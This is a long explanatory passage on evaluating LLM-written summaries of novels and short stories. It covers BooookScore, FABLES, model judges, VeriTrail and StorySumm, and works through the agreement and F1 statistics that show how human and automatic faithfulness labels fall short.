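Newer results from a different test suggest that coherence is still a problem. According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), researchers working on the 2025 benchmark FlawedFictions found over 50 percent more plot holes in model-written summaries than in the human-written originals. A plot hole roughly corresponds to an inconsistency or a causal omission in BooookScore.

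Chang and colleagues also wanted to know whether people prefer the more coherent summary. The four annotators compared GPT-4's incremental and hierarchical summaries of the same 100 books:

| | Incremental better | Hierarchical better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 83 | 11 | 6 |
| Structure | 35 | 59 | 6 |
| Logic | 38 | 53 | 9 |
| Overall | 44 | 54 | 2 |

Annotators preferred hierarchical merging on structure and logic, which matches the scores. They also preferred it overall, but only by 54 to 44, a margin small enough to be chance, despite a gap of seven or eight points in BooookScore. Some annotators accepted a less coherent summary because it was more detailed. The researchers concluded that overall preferences are highly subjective and don't correlate with the score.

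Like the score itself, these preferences don't measure accuracy, because the annotators again compared summaries without the books. They could see that one summary had more detail, but not whether the details were correct.

### A false ending with the same score

Suppose the last three sentences of the 40-sentence summary of the ferry novel are faithful and clear: Marta finds a ledger proving their father took the money, she burns it, and she makes peace with Joss. GPT-4 flags none of them. Now suppose an invented ending replaces them, in which Joss admits he took the money to pay a gambling debt, he works for a year to repay it, and Marta forgives him. This ending is just as clear and fits everything before it, so GPT-4 has no reason to flag it, and the score is still 34/40, or 85.

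The change can't affect the formula's output, because the only inputs are the fixed prompt, the summary and the sentence. Replacing the ferry novel with any other book wouldn't affect the output either.

The false summary can even score higher than a true one. Suppose a third version keeps the true ending but leaves out the ledger, so that Marta makes peace with Joss for no apparent reason. GPT-4 flags that sentence as a causal omission, which leaves 33 clear sentences out of 40 and lowers the score to 82.5. A model could also raise its score by deleting a confusing sentence instead of explaining it. Without the sentence about Hanne, the original summary would score 34/39, or 87.2.

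In its summary of Janika Oza's *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, Claude 2 gave the wrong mother for a character called Hari. GPT-4's summary gave his parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another. BooookScore could penalise GPT-4 for the contradiction, but not Claude 2 for being consistently wrong.

The score is a poor guide to coverage. With its large chunks, Claude 2 had the highest score of any model on incremental updating, but it tended to concentrate on the end of a book. Its summary of the same novel left out the whole story of the family's first generation.

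Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they left faithfulness out because the books were so long. Marking the summaries took about 100 hours in total. Reading the books would have taken 1,200 hours, at the 12 hours per book that OpenAI's labellers had needed. The researchers also tried two automatic measures that use the source, BLANC and SUPERT, but the scores barely differed between models. Both measures ranked Claude 2 with large chunks below GPT-3.5 Turbo, contrary to what the researchers saw when they read the summaries.

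### How later work treats the score

Its creators present BooookScore as a measure of coherence only. On the UMass Amherst NLP group's *book summarization* page, they call this restriction "a major limitation", which they tried to address with FABLES, a study of faithfulness. They also describe the score there as aligning well with human judgment. That fairly describes the accepted flags and the similar averages, but a reader could easily take it to mean that people prefer summaries with high scores.

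*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) misstates the annotators' preferences. It uses incremental updating to summarise novels for a model judge, citing Chang and colleagues for the claim that this method "aligns better with human preferences". The annotators did prefer incremental summaries for their detail, by 83 to 11, but they slightly preferred the other method overall.

Other researchers have used the prompting strategies without BooookScore itself. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, start from hierarchical merging, the strategy with the better coherence scores, and warn that repeated merging can amplify a model's hallucinations. They therefore give the model passages from the source at each merge, either alongside the earlier summaries or in place of them. They tested this with Llama 3.1 on 194 literary works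 published after 2022 and on 151 sets of court documents. It beat plain merging on nearly every measure, but they measured only faithfulness and similarity to a reference summary, so whether the extra passages made the summaries harder to follow is an open question. *NexusSum* likewise reports its main results in BERTScore and ROUGE.

Newer evaluations that include coherence can define it more narrowly. The judge in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* is told that coherence means surface readability and linguistic quality, and scores it from 1 to 5, separately from faithfulness and informativeness. Under that definition, a well-written summary that doesn't explain why Marta forgives Joss could get full marks for coherence, although BooookScore would count the missing motive as an error.

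## FABLES: readers of new novels check each claim

Because reading the books would have taken too long, Chang and colleagues didn't check whether summaries were faithful to them. All four then worked with Kim and others on FABLES, a collection of 3,158 labeled claims from machine-written summaries of new novels. To avoid most of the reading, this larger group hired people who had already read a novel for pleasure to check summaries of it one claim at a time.

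### Hiring people who had already read the book

The researchers used Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, to recruit 14 native English speakers who reported having read at least one English book published in 2023 or 2024. They bought electronic copies of 26 books that these people listed, with an average length of 121,000 tokens. Models were unlikely to have memorised novels this new, though the list also includes two older ones, *Sorrow and Bliss* (2020) and *Flawless* (2022), and a work of non-fiction, *The Wager*.

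In February 2024, five models summarised every book by hierarchical merging, which produced 130 summaries. One annotator received all five summaries of a book in random order. Each appeared as a list of claims next to the searchable text of the book, and the annotator chose one of four labels for each claim:

- **Faithful:** the claim reflects the story accurately.
- **Unfaithful:** the claim misrepresents the story.
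- **Partial support:** the book backs up only part of the claim.
- **Can't verify:** the annotator cannot decide.

Annotators also copied quotations from the book as evidence, explained many of their decisions and wrote a general comment on every summary. Annotating a book took about 11 hours and paid $200, so the whole collection cost $5,200, or $1.65 per claim. If the annotators had first needed 12 hours to read each book, as OpenAI's labellers did, the total cost would have more than doubled at the same hourly rate.

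### Splitting a summary into claims

FActScore, a measure that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the precedent for this approach. It splits machine-written biographies into short factual claims and checks each against a knowledge source. A claim about a novel usually needs more context than a biographical fact such as a birthplace, so Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 to use names instead of pronouns, include the time, place and cause where possible, and keep each claim to at most two sentences.

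Rebecca Ross's *Divine Rivals* is about Iris Winnow, a young reporter whose brother Forest is fighting in a war between two gods. In Claude 3 Opus's summary, she hasn't heard from him in months and becomes a war correspondent to find him. In GPT-4's version of the claim, Iris Winnow becomes a war correspondent after not hearing from her brother Forest for months. This version includes the necessary names but omits her motive. If the summary had given a false motive, an annotator reading only this claim would have missed the error.

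Kim and colleagues found that such losses were rare and minor. They traced all of 100 randomly chosen claims back to the summaries. In another 20 summaries, 3.8 percent of the sentences had no corresponding claim, and most of those were generic remarks about intrigue and danger. Splitting can also damage a claim. In Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals*, a town prepares for battle against "an unknown enemy - Dacre, the god of the Underlings". The list of claims splits this into two items, a battle against an unknown enemy and the fragment "Dacre, the god of the Underlings," which nobody can label as true or false. The prompt told GPT-4 to separate claims with a dash, so a program probably cut the sentence at the dash it already contained.

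### How far to trust the labels

Most books had only one annotator. For two of them, the researchers found another person who had read the book, and this person labelled 115 of the same claims. The two readers agreed on 91.3 percent, or 105 claims. Much of that agreement would arise by chance, since most claims are faithful. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that would result if both people assigned labels at random in their usual proportions:

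κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.621, which they call substantial. It implies a chance agreement of about 77 percent.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how well the readers agreed about unfaithful claims. If the only labels were accept and reject, and both readers rejected the same number of claims, each would have rejected about 15, with 10 in common. They would then have agreed on only half of the 20 claims that at least one of them rejected. The label "faithful" is therefore probably much more dependable than "unfaithful", which matters because researchers test model judges mainly on the unfaithful claims.

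The researchers also tested whether each annotator labelled consistently. For five books, they compared claims with the same meaning in the first and last summaries the annotator labelled. The labels matched in all 46 pairs. This is good evidence against careless labelling, at least for content prominent enough to appear in two models' summaries, but not against misreadings, because someone who misremembers a scene will probably make the same mistake twice. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues also warn in *STORYSUMM* (2024) that even several annotators may accept a summary and miss mistakes that are obvious once someone points them out.

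### What the readers found in 2024

All five models are now obsolete, so the results are history. The table gives the percentage of claims with each label.

| Summariser | Chunk size in tokens | Faithful | Partial support | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
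| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 2.7 |

The models worked with very different chunk sizes, and most of the books fit in a single chunk for Claude 3 Opus. Chunk size alone can't explain its lead, because GPT-4 Turbo also had large chunks and was no more faithful than GPT-4 with small ones. Claude's percentages cover only 24 of the 26 books. For the other two, it declined to merge the chunk summaries because their contents didn't seem to belong together. In one case, the second summary described only a table of contents or similar material.

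Few summaries may be free of errors even when a high share of claims are faithful. Claude's summaries had about 23 claims each, so if each claim independently had a 91 percent chance of being faithful, only 11 percent of summaries would be free of errors (0.91^23). Only four or five of the 130 summaries were entirely faithful (Kim and colleagues report both counts). In the worst summaries, up to two thirds of the claims were at least partly wrong.

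### Kinds of unfaithful claims

The researchers classified 205 unfaithful claims and set aside 42 that were unclear. About 39 percent of the errors concern the state of a character or relationship, and 32 percent concern events. Another 11 percent concern causes, and 11 percent concern features of the whole book, such as its themes or structure. The remaining 8 percent concern what characters think or feel.

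In Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals*, for example, Iris's rival Roman is under pressure from his father to join the family business. In the novel, according to the annotator, his father bribes people to get him his dream job. In another summary, a woman's abusive former boyfriend becomes a murder suspect because the murders are so meticulous. In the book, he becomes a suspect because he abused her.

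An annotator can refute some claims with one sentence from the book. When a model placed a gathering at Victor's house, the annotator only needed the sentence that places it at Helen's. Refuting other claims may require combining several facts. One such claim was that two characters, Alex and Jack, bond over their shared experiences. Jack comes from a wealthy home and Alex evidently doesn't, so they have no such experiences, although this is never stated outright in the novel. Kim and colleagues call this indirect reasoning, a category that also includes arguing that nothing in the book supports a claim. Indirect reasoning was required for 50.2 percent of the errors and direct reasoning for 36.8 percent. The rest depended on subjective judgment or on information from outside the book.

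The sample entry that Kim and colleagues published with the data includes a case of outside information. Claude 3 Opus called *Wildfire* the first book in its series, and the annotator marked this as unfaithful because it is the second, while noting that the book itself doesn't mention this. The label is right because the book doesn't support the claim, but the annotator's reason relies on a fact from outside the book. The same annotator might well have accepted the correct statement that *Wildfire* is the second book, even though the text doesn't support that either.

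The entry also illustrates why it is useful to check claims individually. The annotator had just rejected one claim but still wrote in the general comment on the summary that "the claims are factual".

### What claim checks miss

GPT-4 Turbo's summary of *Divine Rivals* mentions that Iris exchanges letters with a mysterious figure called Carver but omits that Carver is Roman, the rival she falls in love with. Every claim about Carver and Roman can be faithful even though the summary lacks the central twist of the plot. One annotator complained about a summary with this omission.

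That complaint was recorded only because the annotators also wrote general comments. Kim and colleagues sorted the omissions in those comments into five types: characters, events, relationships, themes, and attributes (details about characters or events). Carver's identity counts as an attribute. For most models, missing events were the most common type, with rates ranging from 33 percent of summaries by Claude 3 Opus to 65 percent by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Annotators found that an important character was missing from 23 percent of summaries by GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral.

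Annotators reported at least one omission of any type in 52 percent of Claude's summaries, 65 percent of GPT-4's and Mixtral's, 81 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's and 85 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The models ranked differently by share of faithful claims, with Mixtral last. The true omission rates may be higher, because annotators were not asked to list every omission.

Checking claims one at a time also misses events told in the wrong order, which annotators noticed in a third of Claude's summaries and 62 percent of Mixtral's. It misses poor balance too. At least 20 percent of Claude's summaries gave too much space to the end of the book, although the model had usually received the whole text. Vague claims are a related problem. The claim in GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of *Divine Rivals* that Iris struggles with loneliness and worry is easy to accept, but it counts as much towards the score as a precise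 claim about the plot. Annotators called 38.5 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries vague or generic, and none of Claude's.

Other complaints concerned material that isn't part of the story. Books often end with acknowledgements or a note about the author, and the researchers had left these pages in. GPT-4 Turbo turned a mention of one fantasy author's social media accounts into four modern characters, including an Instagram influencer and a TikTok creator. An annotator pointed out that the novel isn't set in the modern world. Claim checks do catch inventions like these, because a reader knows that the characters don't exist.

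### Model judges on the same claims

At 40 dollars per summary, human checking was too expensive to repeat for each new model, so the researchers tried model judges. They gave a judge one claim and some text and asked whether the claim was true or false based on the text. To limit the cost, they used seven books of under 125,000 tokens, each with at least one unfaithful claim. They also left out the 143 claims from these books labeled "partial support" or "can't verify", which are presumably the hardest. That left 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful claims.

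The last two rows of the table give the scores that two imaginary checkers would get if each gave every claim the same label.

| Judge | Text it received | F1, faithful | F1, unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 0.305 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five retrieved passages | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Annotators' quotations | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Whole book | 0.932 | 0.386 |
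| Claude 3 Opus | Whole book | 0.955 | 0.582 |
| Rejects every claim | None | 0 | 0.174 |
| Accepts every claim | None | 0.950 | 0 |

Without any text from the books, GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse on unfaithful claims than a checker that rejects every claim. It also rejected most of the faithful claims, so it apparently wasn't recalling the plots or accepting whatever sounded plausible.

With quotations chosen by people who knew the book, GPT-4 Turbo did hardly better on unfaithful claims than with retrieved passages, and worse on faithful ones. One reason is that claims contain names while quotations often contain pronouns. In the invented ferry novel, an annotator might support the claim that Marta moves the cash box into her cabin by quoting "She carried it below and turned the key." That sentence alone doesn't identify "she" or "it." In a test on all 26 books, the quotations averaged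 244 tokens for the claims that the judge accepted and 149 for those it rejected, which suggests that it rejected many claims for lack of context. For *Romantic Comedy*, it accepted only about 20 percent of the faithful claims.

Quotations and retrieved passages are also of little use for checking broad claims, such as that a story is mostly linear, or claims about events that never happen. About 19 percent of the annotators' objections were that nothing in the book supports the claim. Retrieving longer passages improved the scores, but using the whole book still worked better.

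Even when given the whole book, Claude 3 Opus accepted 28 of the 69 unfaithful claims as faithful. Three quarters of those 28 required indirect reasoning, compared with 63 percent of all unfaithful claims in the seven books. Kim and colleagues conclude that the judges have trouble with such reasoning, though the difference is only three or four claims. Adding GPT-4 Turbo as a second judge would not have helped much, because it accepted at least 24 of the same 28.

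The whole-book checks with Claude cost about $1,070, or $1.48 per claim. That is only 17 cents less per claim than human annotation, although prices have changed since.

### What an F1 of 0.955 means when most claims are faithful

The 0.955 for Claude 3 Opus on faithful claims sounds impressive, but it needs to be compared with a checker that accepts everything. Such a checker is right about 654 of 723 claims, so its precision for the faithful label is 0.905. Its recall is 1, because it never rejects a faithful claim:

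F1 = 2 × 0.905 × 1 / (0.905 + 1) = 0.950

By this measure, Claude was better than no checking at all by only 0.005. GPT-4 Turbo, with 0.932, was worse.

Claude rejected 72 claims, 41 of them unfaithful and 31 faithful. Its precision on unfaithful claims was therefore 57 percent and its recall was 59 percent, for an F1 of 0.582. Its balanced accuracy was 77 percent, compared with 67 percent for GPT-4 Turbo.

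The judge's results would look worse if it were checking a better summariser. In this test, 9.5 percent of the claims were unfaithful. With Claude 3 Opus as the summariser, the share was about 2 percent. At that rate, if the judge still caught 59.4 percent of unfaithful claims and wrongly rejected 4.7 percent of faithful ones, then among 1,000 claims it would catch 12 of the 20 unfaithful ones and wrongly reject 46 of the 980 faithful ones. Only about a fifth of its rejections would be correct, and its F1 on unfaithful claims would drop to about 0.30. Its F1 on faithful claims would be 0.972, lower than the 0.990 of a checker that accepts everything.

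Kim and colleagues published counts that can be used to check whether such a judge at least ranks summarisers correctly. For each summariser, the table compares the percentage of claims that the annotators marked as unfaithful with the percentage that Claude 3 Opus rejected.

| Summariser | Annotators | Claude 3 Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11.1 | 8.0 |
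| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.7 | 10.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.5 | 15.0 |

GPT-4 falls from second place to fourth, behind Mixtral, because the judge rejected 10 of its faithful claims but only three of Mixtral's. These counts are small, so another seven books might give a different order. Still, the judge agreed with the annotators only about which summariser was best and which was worst.

### Later tests

The judges' poor results can't be due only to the length of a novel. *STORYSUMM* applied the same method to summaries of short stories, using GPT-4, and reported a balanced accuracy of 67 percent.

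*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) is the main follow-up on the FABLES novels. Its method uses the intermediate summaries that hierarchical merging produces. Kim and colleagues hadn't kept all of these, so Metropolitansky and Larson generated new summaries of 22 of the books and extracted 734 claims. They reused the old labels for the 48 percent of claims that repeated something the FABLES annotators had already accepted, and labelled the rest themselves. About 14 percent of the claims were "not fully supported". This category includes partly supported claims, so the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

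VeriTrail checks a claim by working backwards from the final summary:

1. A model reads the texts that went into the final summary, in batches of 40 sentences, and picks out the sentences that strongly imply that the claim is true or false.
2. The model decides whether this evidence supports the claim.
3. If it does, the program moves to the texts from which those passages were made. If it doesn't, the program either stops and rejects the claim or continues with all the texts one level down, depending on a setting.
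4. The process repeats until it reaches the book itself.

Suppose a model invents Joss's confession while summarising one chunk of the ferry novel, and the later merges preserve it. Because the intermediate summaries support the claim, the program traces it back to the text of that chunk, finds no sentence that supports it, and rejects it. The program can also report which stage introduced the error.

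The table gives results for this method and for simpler ones, in percent. Recall and precision are those for unsupported claims.

| Method | Model | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book | GPT-4.1 Mini | 17.7 | 68.0 | 58.2 |
| Whole book | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.2 | 33.7 | 60.8 |
| 15 retrieved chunks | GPT-4o | 69.8 | 39.6 | 76.5 |
| VeriTrail, stopping at one negative verdict | GPT-4o | 86.5 | 44.1 | 84.6 |
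| VeriTrail, stopping at three in a row | GPT-4o | 70.8 | 75.6 | 83.6 |

Here retrieval did much better than giving the judge the whole book, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found. But this judge received fifteen chunks of up to 2,048 tokens, about a quarter of an average book in this set, whereas the earlier judge received about one percent. The models also differ, and GPT-4.1 Mini is a small one. Metropolitansky and Larson also chose the number of chunks that gave the best result on these same claims, which slightly inflates the retrieval score.

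The prompt mattered less for the whole-book judge. On six of the books, GPT-4.1 Mini had a balanced accuracy of 63 percent with the short true-or-false prompt from FABLES and 60 percent with VeriTrail's much longer one.

VeriTrail's advantage on novels came mainly from having a model search the text for evidence in small batches. When the researchers replaced that step with ordinary retrieval but kept the backward tracing, most of the advantage disappeared. The batch search may therefore also help check summaries that a model writes in one pass, which have no intermediate texts to trace. However, it is expensive with GPT-4o. Checking a claim cost between $0.90 and $1.20, compared with $0.12 for retrieval, although cheaper models brought VeriTrail's cost below $0.10.

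No one appears to have published a test of a 2026 model on the FABLES labels. The results would be harder to interpret now, because the novels are no longer new and the summaries and labels have been online since 2024, so a recent model may have seen both the plots and the labels in training. *LongNovel* (2026) tests judges of long-novel summaries on its own books and labels.

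## StorySumm: errors that careful human checkers miss

The scores for model judges in FABLES depend on whether the annotators are right. If an annotator accepts a false claim and a judge rejects it, the judge loses points for a correct answer. Rechecking the labels on a novel requires another person who has read it, so researchers have mostly studied this problem on shorter texts, where several people can read the whole source and compare results.

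### Why smaller units produce more agreement

Only 44 of the 162 papers surveyed by Krishna and colleagues had people grade long summaries. Of those, 33 used several annotators per summary, but only 12 reported how well the annotators agreed.

In 37 of those 44 papers, annotators judged each summary as a whole. Krishna and colleagues instead had annotators judge single clauses, and took the share of accepted clauses as the score. The spread in scores fell more on science fiction stories, from 18.5 to 6.8 points, than on biomedical articles, from 11.8 to 7.3.

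There are two likely reasons. One is that annotators no longer have to turn an impression into a number. Suppose two people both notice that Joss never confesses in the invented ferry novel. One thinks the error ruins the summary and gives it 50 out of 100, while the other gives it 85. If they judge the six statements separately, both reject one and arrive at 83. The other reason is that in a summary of 40 clauses, a dispute over one changes the score by only 2.5 points, and disputes in opposite directions cancel out. This would reduce the spread of scores even if people disagreed about individual clauses as often as before.

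For the stories, the whole-summary ratings came from an earlier study with different annotators, so some of the drop may be due to that difference rather than the method.

Annotators can agree and still be wrong, but Krishna and colleagues also tested accuracy in a separate experiment. They planted wrong names or negations in 50 of 100 clauses from human-written summaries, and annotators labelled 93 percent of the clauses correctly. However, a swapped name is probably easier to notice than many of the errors language models make. Highlighting relevant passages in the source didn't help, and most of the annotators they questioned said they had to read the whole source anyway.

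### Three groups of checkers

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues built the *STORYSUMM* dataset to find out how many real errors people miss. They took 32 short stories, averaging under 800 words, by amateur writers on Reddit. Three models summarised each story, producing 96 summaries of about 140 words each.

The researchers first compared paid workers from Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Four people from each labelled whole summaries, and a summary counted as faithful if at least three of them accepted it. By this rule, the Mechanical Turk workers accepted 97 percent of the summaries and the Upwork workers accepted 64 percent. The researchers did the same task and accepted 45 percent. The 64 and 45 percent figures match those reported elsewhere in the paper for the 33 summaries by older models, so the comparison probably covers only those. The researchers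 accepted 55 percent of all 96 summaries.

StorySumm's main labels come from three Upwork workers, who judged every summary sentence and explained each rejection. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two workers rejected the same sentence, which happened in 35 of the 96 summaries. Agreement on individual sentences was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85.

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to three or more people. The formula is the same, but the observed agreement *p*ₒ is now the average share of pairs of annotators who agree on an item. Suppose three people label 100 sentences. All of them accept 91 and reject 6, and on the remaining 3 a single person objects. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees on each of those, so *p*ₒ is (97 + 3 × 1/3) / 100, or 0.98. Rejections make up 7 percent of all the labels, so the chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93², or 0.87:

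κ = (0.98 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.85

Now suppose that ten of the 91 sentences everyone accepted contain errors. Kappa is still 0.85, because the formula uses only the labels.

In StorySumm, three of the researchers, whom the paper calls experts, labelled each summary as a whole and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a common answer. This took about ten hours. Before the discussions, all three agreed on only 46 percent of the summaries, compared with the 25 percent expected from coin tosses. They ultimately rejected 43 summaries, including 19 unfaithful ones that the annotators had passed, but they missed 11 unfaithful summaries that the annotators had caught.

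The experts found more errors even though they used the coarser method, which produces less agreement. Discussion probably helped, because a person who notices an error can show it to the others. Under the annotators' majority rule, an error only one of them noticed didn't count.

### A valentine's dinner

In one of the stories, a man asks a woman to be his valentine and she says yes. He spends the next day dreaming of her and repeating that her heart is his. He cooks pasta with white sauce and puts a white rose by the plate. When she arrives, she is puzzled to see only one plate. He stabs her, careful not to pierce her heart, then cuts it out and eats it with the pasta. He will look for someone new in eleven months.

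Claude 2's summary begins by saying that the protagonist "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day". The annotators accepted this sentence. The opening of the story seems to support it, since he hopes for a yes and daydreams about the woman, and an annotator looking for matching passages will find several. Only the ending makes clear that he wanted her literal heart and had invited her in order to kill her.

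In ChatGPT's summary, he prepares a meal "for her". This is also wrong, because the single plate shows that he cooked for himself. *STORYSUMM* lists this among the errors that only one group of checkers caught. The third summary, by an older OpenAI model, mentions "a meal with a single plate" and avoids the mistake.

The first of these errors is debatable. The narrator calls his next victim "a new love", so one could argue that Claude's summary uses the word as he does. Other hard cases are plain mistakes about small details. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then calls her a Karen, but the summary attributes both actions to the same man. The errors that everyone caught tend to concern main events. In one summary, for example, a boy agrees to enter rehab too early in the story.

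### Judging errors that a model proposes

The researchers also tried a hybrid method, in which GPT-4 suggested errors and people judged them. They used one prompt to request as many inconsistencies between story and summary as GPT-4 could find, and another to request the most inconsistent detail. In both, they told GPT-4 not to answer that there were no inconsistencies. Three new Upwork workers read the suggestions, wrote why they agreed or disagreed with each, and then labelled the whole summary.

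With this help, the workers rejected 65 summaries, far more than either of the other groups. The annotators had passed 36 of these. The researchers reviewed the proposed errors and threw out the false ones, which left 21 of the 36 with confirmed errors.

One false suggestion was about a story whose narrator, Hope, steals the identities of dead girls because of a curse. GPT-4 suggested that the summary was wrong to call her a victim of the curse, and the workers agreed. The story says "She cursed my father", but continues "with me as the vessel", and Hope later says the curse condemned her to this life. The objection sounded precise and had a quotation to support it, and the workers apparently didn't weigh it against the rest of the story. They did reject GPT-4's other two suggestions about this summary.

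On the 33 summaries by older models, showing workers Claude's critique of each summary did not make their judgments more accurate. Measured against the final labels, these workers had a balanced accuracy of 49 percent, compared with 74 percent for workers who had no help and 86 percent for the hybrid method. This comparison favours the hybrid method, whose findings are part of the final labels, and only eight of the 33 summaries were faithful.

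Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, used the same idea on a larger set of news summaries. They prompted a model to propose as many errors as possible and personally reviewed the proposals. The number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent, 128 contained errors. The researchers removed 181 examples because they couldn't decide about some of the proposed errors. The best of the four models they then tested had an F1 of 0.67 at finding individual errors.

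Labels made this way include the errors a model can find but still omit those that both the model and the people overlook. A similar model tested against these labels will therefore look like a better judge than it is.

### The merged labels and the automatic metrics

*STORYSUMM* counts a summary as unfaithful in its final labels if the annotators or the experts rejected it, or if the researchers reviewed an error from the hybrid method and kept it. The share of summaries labeled faithful is 63.5 percent under the annotators' labels and 37.5 percent, or 36 of 96, under the final labels.

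The table compares several checkers with the merged labels. The counts follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Checker | Unfaithful summaries caught (of 60) | Faithful summaries rejected (of 36) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, by sentence | 35 | 0 | 79.2 |
| Experts | 43 | 0 | 85.8 |
| Workers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4, claim by claim as in FABLES | 35 | 10 | 65.3 |
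| GPT-4, whole summary | 21 | 7 | 57.8 |
| Claude 3, whole summary | 5 | 0 | 54.2 |
| MiniCheck, a small specialised model | 48 | 31 | 46.9 |

The two zeros for people result from the labeling rule, which counts a summary as unfaithful if either the annotators or the experts rejected it. This rule inflates their balanced accuracy. The merged list of unfaithful summaries is also probably incomplete. The annotators caught 24 of the 43 that the experts found, or 56 percent. If they caught the same share of all unfaithful summaries, the 35 they found would imply a total of about 63. The real total is probably higher, because errors that one group misses are usually hard for the other to see too.

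No automatic method reached 70 percent balanced accuracy. The best one, GPT-4 checking claim by claim, missed 19 of the 40 hard cases. These were unfaithful summaries that at least one of the three groups of human checkers had judged faithful. MiniCheck caught more of them, but only because it rejected nearly every summary. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Incomplete labels can also make a model judge look almost as good as an expert. Measured against the annotators' labels alone, GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 67.1 percent and the experts 68.7 percent. Every error the experts found but the annotators missed was scored as a mistake by the experts. With the merged labels, the gap grows to about 20 points, though some of the increase arises because those labels include the experts' own answers.

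Wrong labels can also change the ranking of automatic checkers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 claims from 14 fact-checking datasets and found that 6.7 percent had the wrong label and 9.1 percent were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine checkers. They reviewed only claims on which at least one large language model disagreed with the label, so they may have missed some errors. This selection may also have favoured large language models over a specialised checker such as MiniCheck.

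### Errors and interpretations

Some disagreements about faithfulness have no right answer. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) marked each sentence in the StorySumm summaries as objective or open to interpretation. Most of the sentences labeled "unfaithful" were also open to interpretation. In one story, a beam of light carries a man off and he meets strange figures. Many readers accept the summary's description of them as aliens, though the story never calls them that.

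The researchers found four sources of such disputes:

- The summary's wording only partly overlaps in meaning with the story's.
- The summary assumes a minor detail.
- The summary skips a step in the chain of causes.
- The summary states outright what the story only implies.

Loose wording was the most common cause of these disputes. Annotators also disagreed about human-written summaries. All three agreed on 76 percent of claims from those summaries and 73 percent of claims from model-written ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With three annotators, full agreement on 73 percent of claims means that at most 82 percent of pairs agree, so kappa can be no higher than 0.82. The 0.85 in StorySumm may therefore be unusually high for this kind of material.

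When Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote claims to remove the ambiguity, full agreement among annotators rose from 36 to 57 percent, and the share of claims that most annotators considered faithful rose from 20 to 89 percent. Many of the original claims must have been close to faithful, since rewording was enough to fix them. A score that counts them as errors equal to an invented murder makes a summariser look worse than most readers would find it.

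### Writers judging summaries of their own stories

In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues asked nine experienced writers for 25 unpublished stories of up to about 10,000 tokens, which no model could have memorised. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarised the stories. The writers, who knew their own stories best, rated the summaries of them from 1 to 4 on faithfulness and three other qualities. Rating the summaries of one story took a writer 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 60 to 90 for the researchers, who had to read the story first.

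The writers gave full marks for faithfulness to 44 percent of GPT-4's summaries, 30 percent of Claude's and 8 percent of Llama's. Most of the errors they marked were about what characters did or felt, often where the story only hints at it. One story ends with "The cold settled into me", by which the writer meant that the narrator dies on a mountain. According to the summary, the narrator decides to stay at the summit.

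Model judges didn't reproduce the writers' ratings. All three models averaged about 0.99 on the claim-by-claim method from FABLES. Claude gave full marks for faithfulness to 85 percent of the summaries, while the writers gave full marks to 27 percent. BooookScore was also nearly the same for all three models, and it did not correlate significantly with the writers' coherence ratings.

Even summaries that the writers gave full marks can contain errors. Seven of the nine writers also highlighted individual mistakes, and the summaries they had given a 4 for faithfulness averaged 0.89 faithfulness errors, about the same as those they had given a 3. *Averaging Bias* found a similar pattern in four datasets of mostly short summaries. A single unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful under the usual definition, but people's labels for whole summaries tended to follow the average quality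 of the sentences. The researchers also looked at summaries that people had passed even though five models all rejected the same sentence. A reviewer checked 78 of these sentences and found 61 unfaithful.

Writers are also biased, because they know what they meant. A writer may mark an interpretation as wrong even though a reader who has only the text could fairly accept it. With only one writer per story, there is no second opinion to reveal such cases.

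### Labels on whole books

The annotators in StorySumm had a story of a page or two in front of them and still judged 25 of the 60 summaries now considered unfaithful to be faithful. Annotators who label claims about whole novels, as in FABLES, have to rely much more on memory. The published percentages of faithful claims in book summaries are therefore probably too high.

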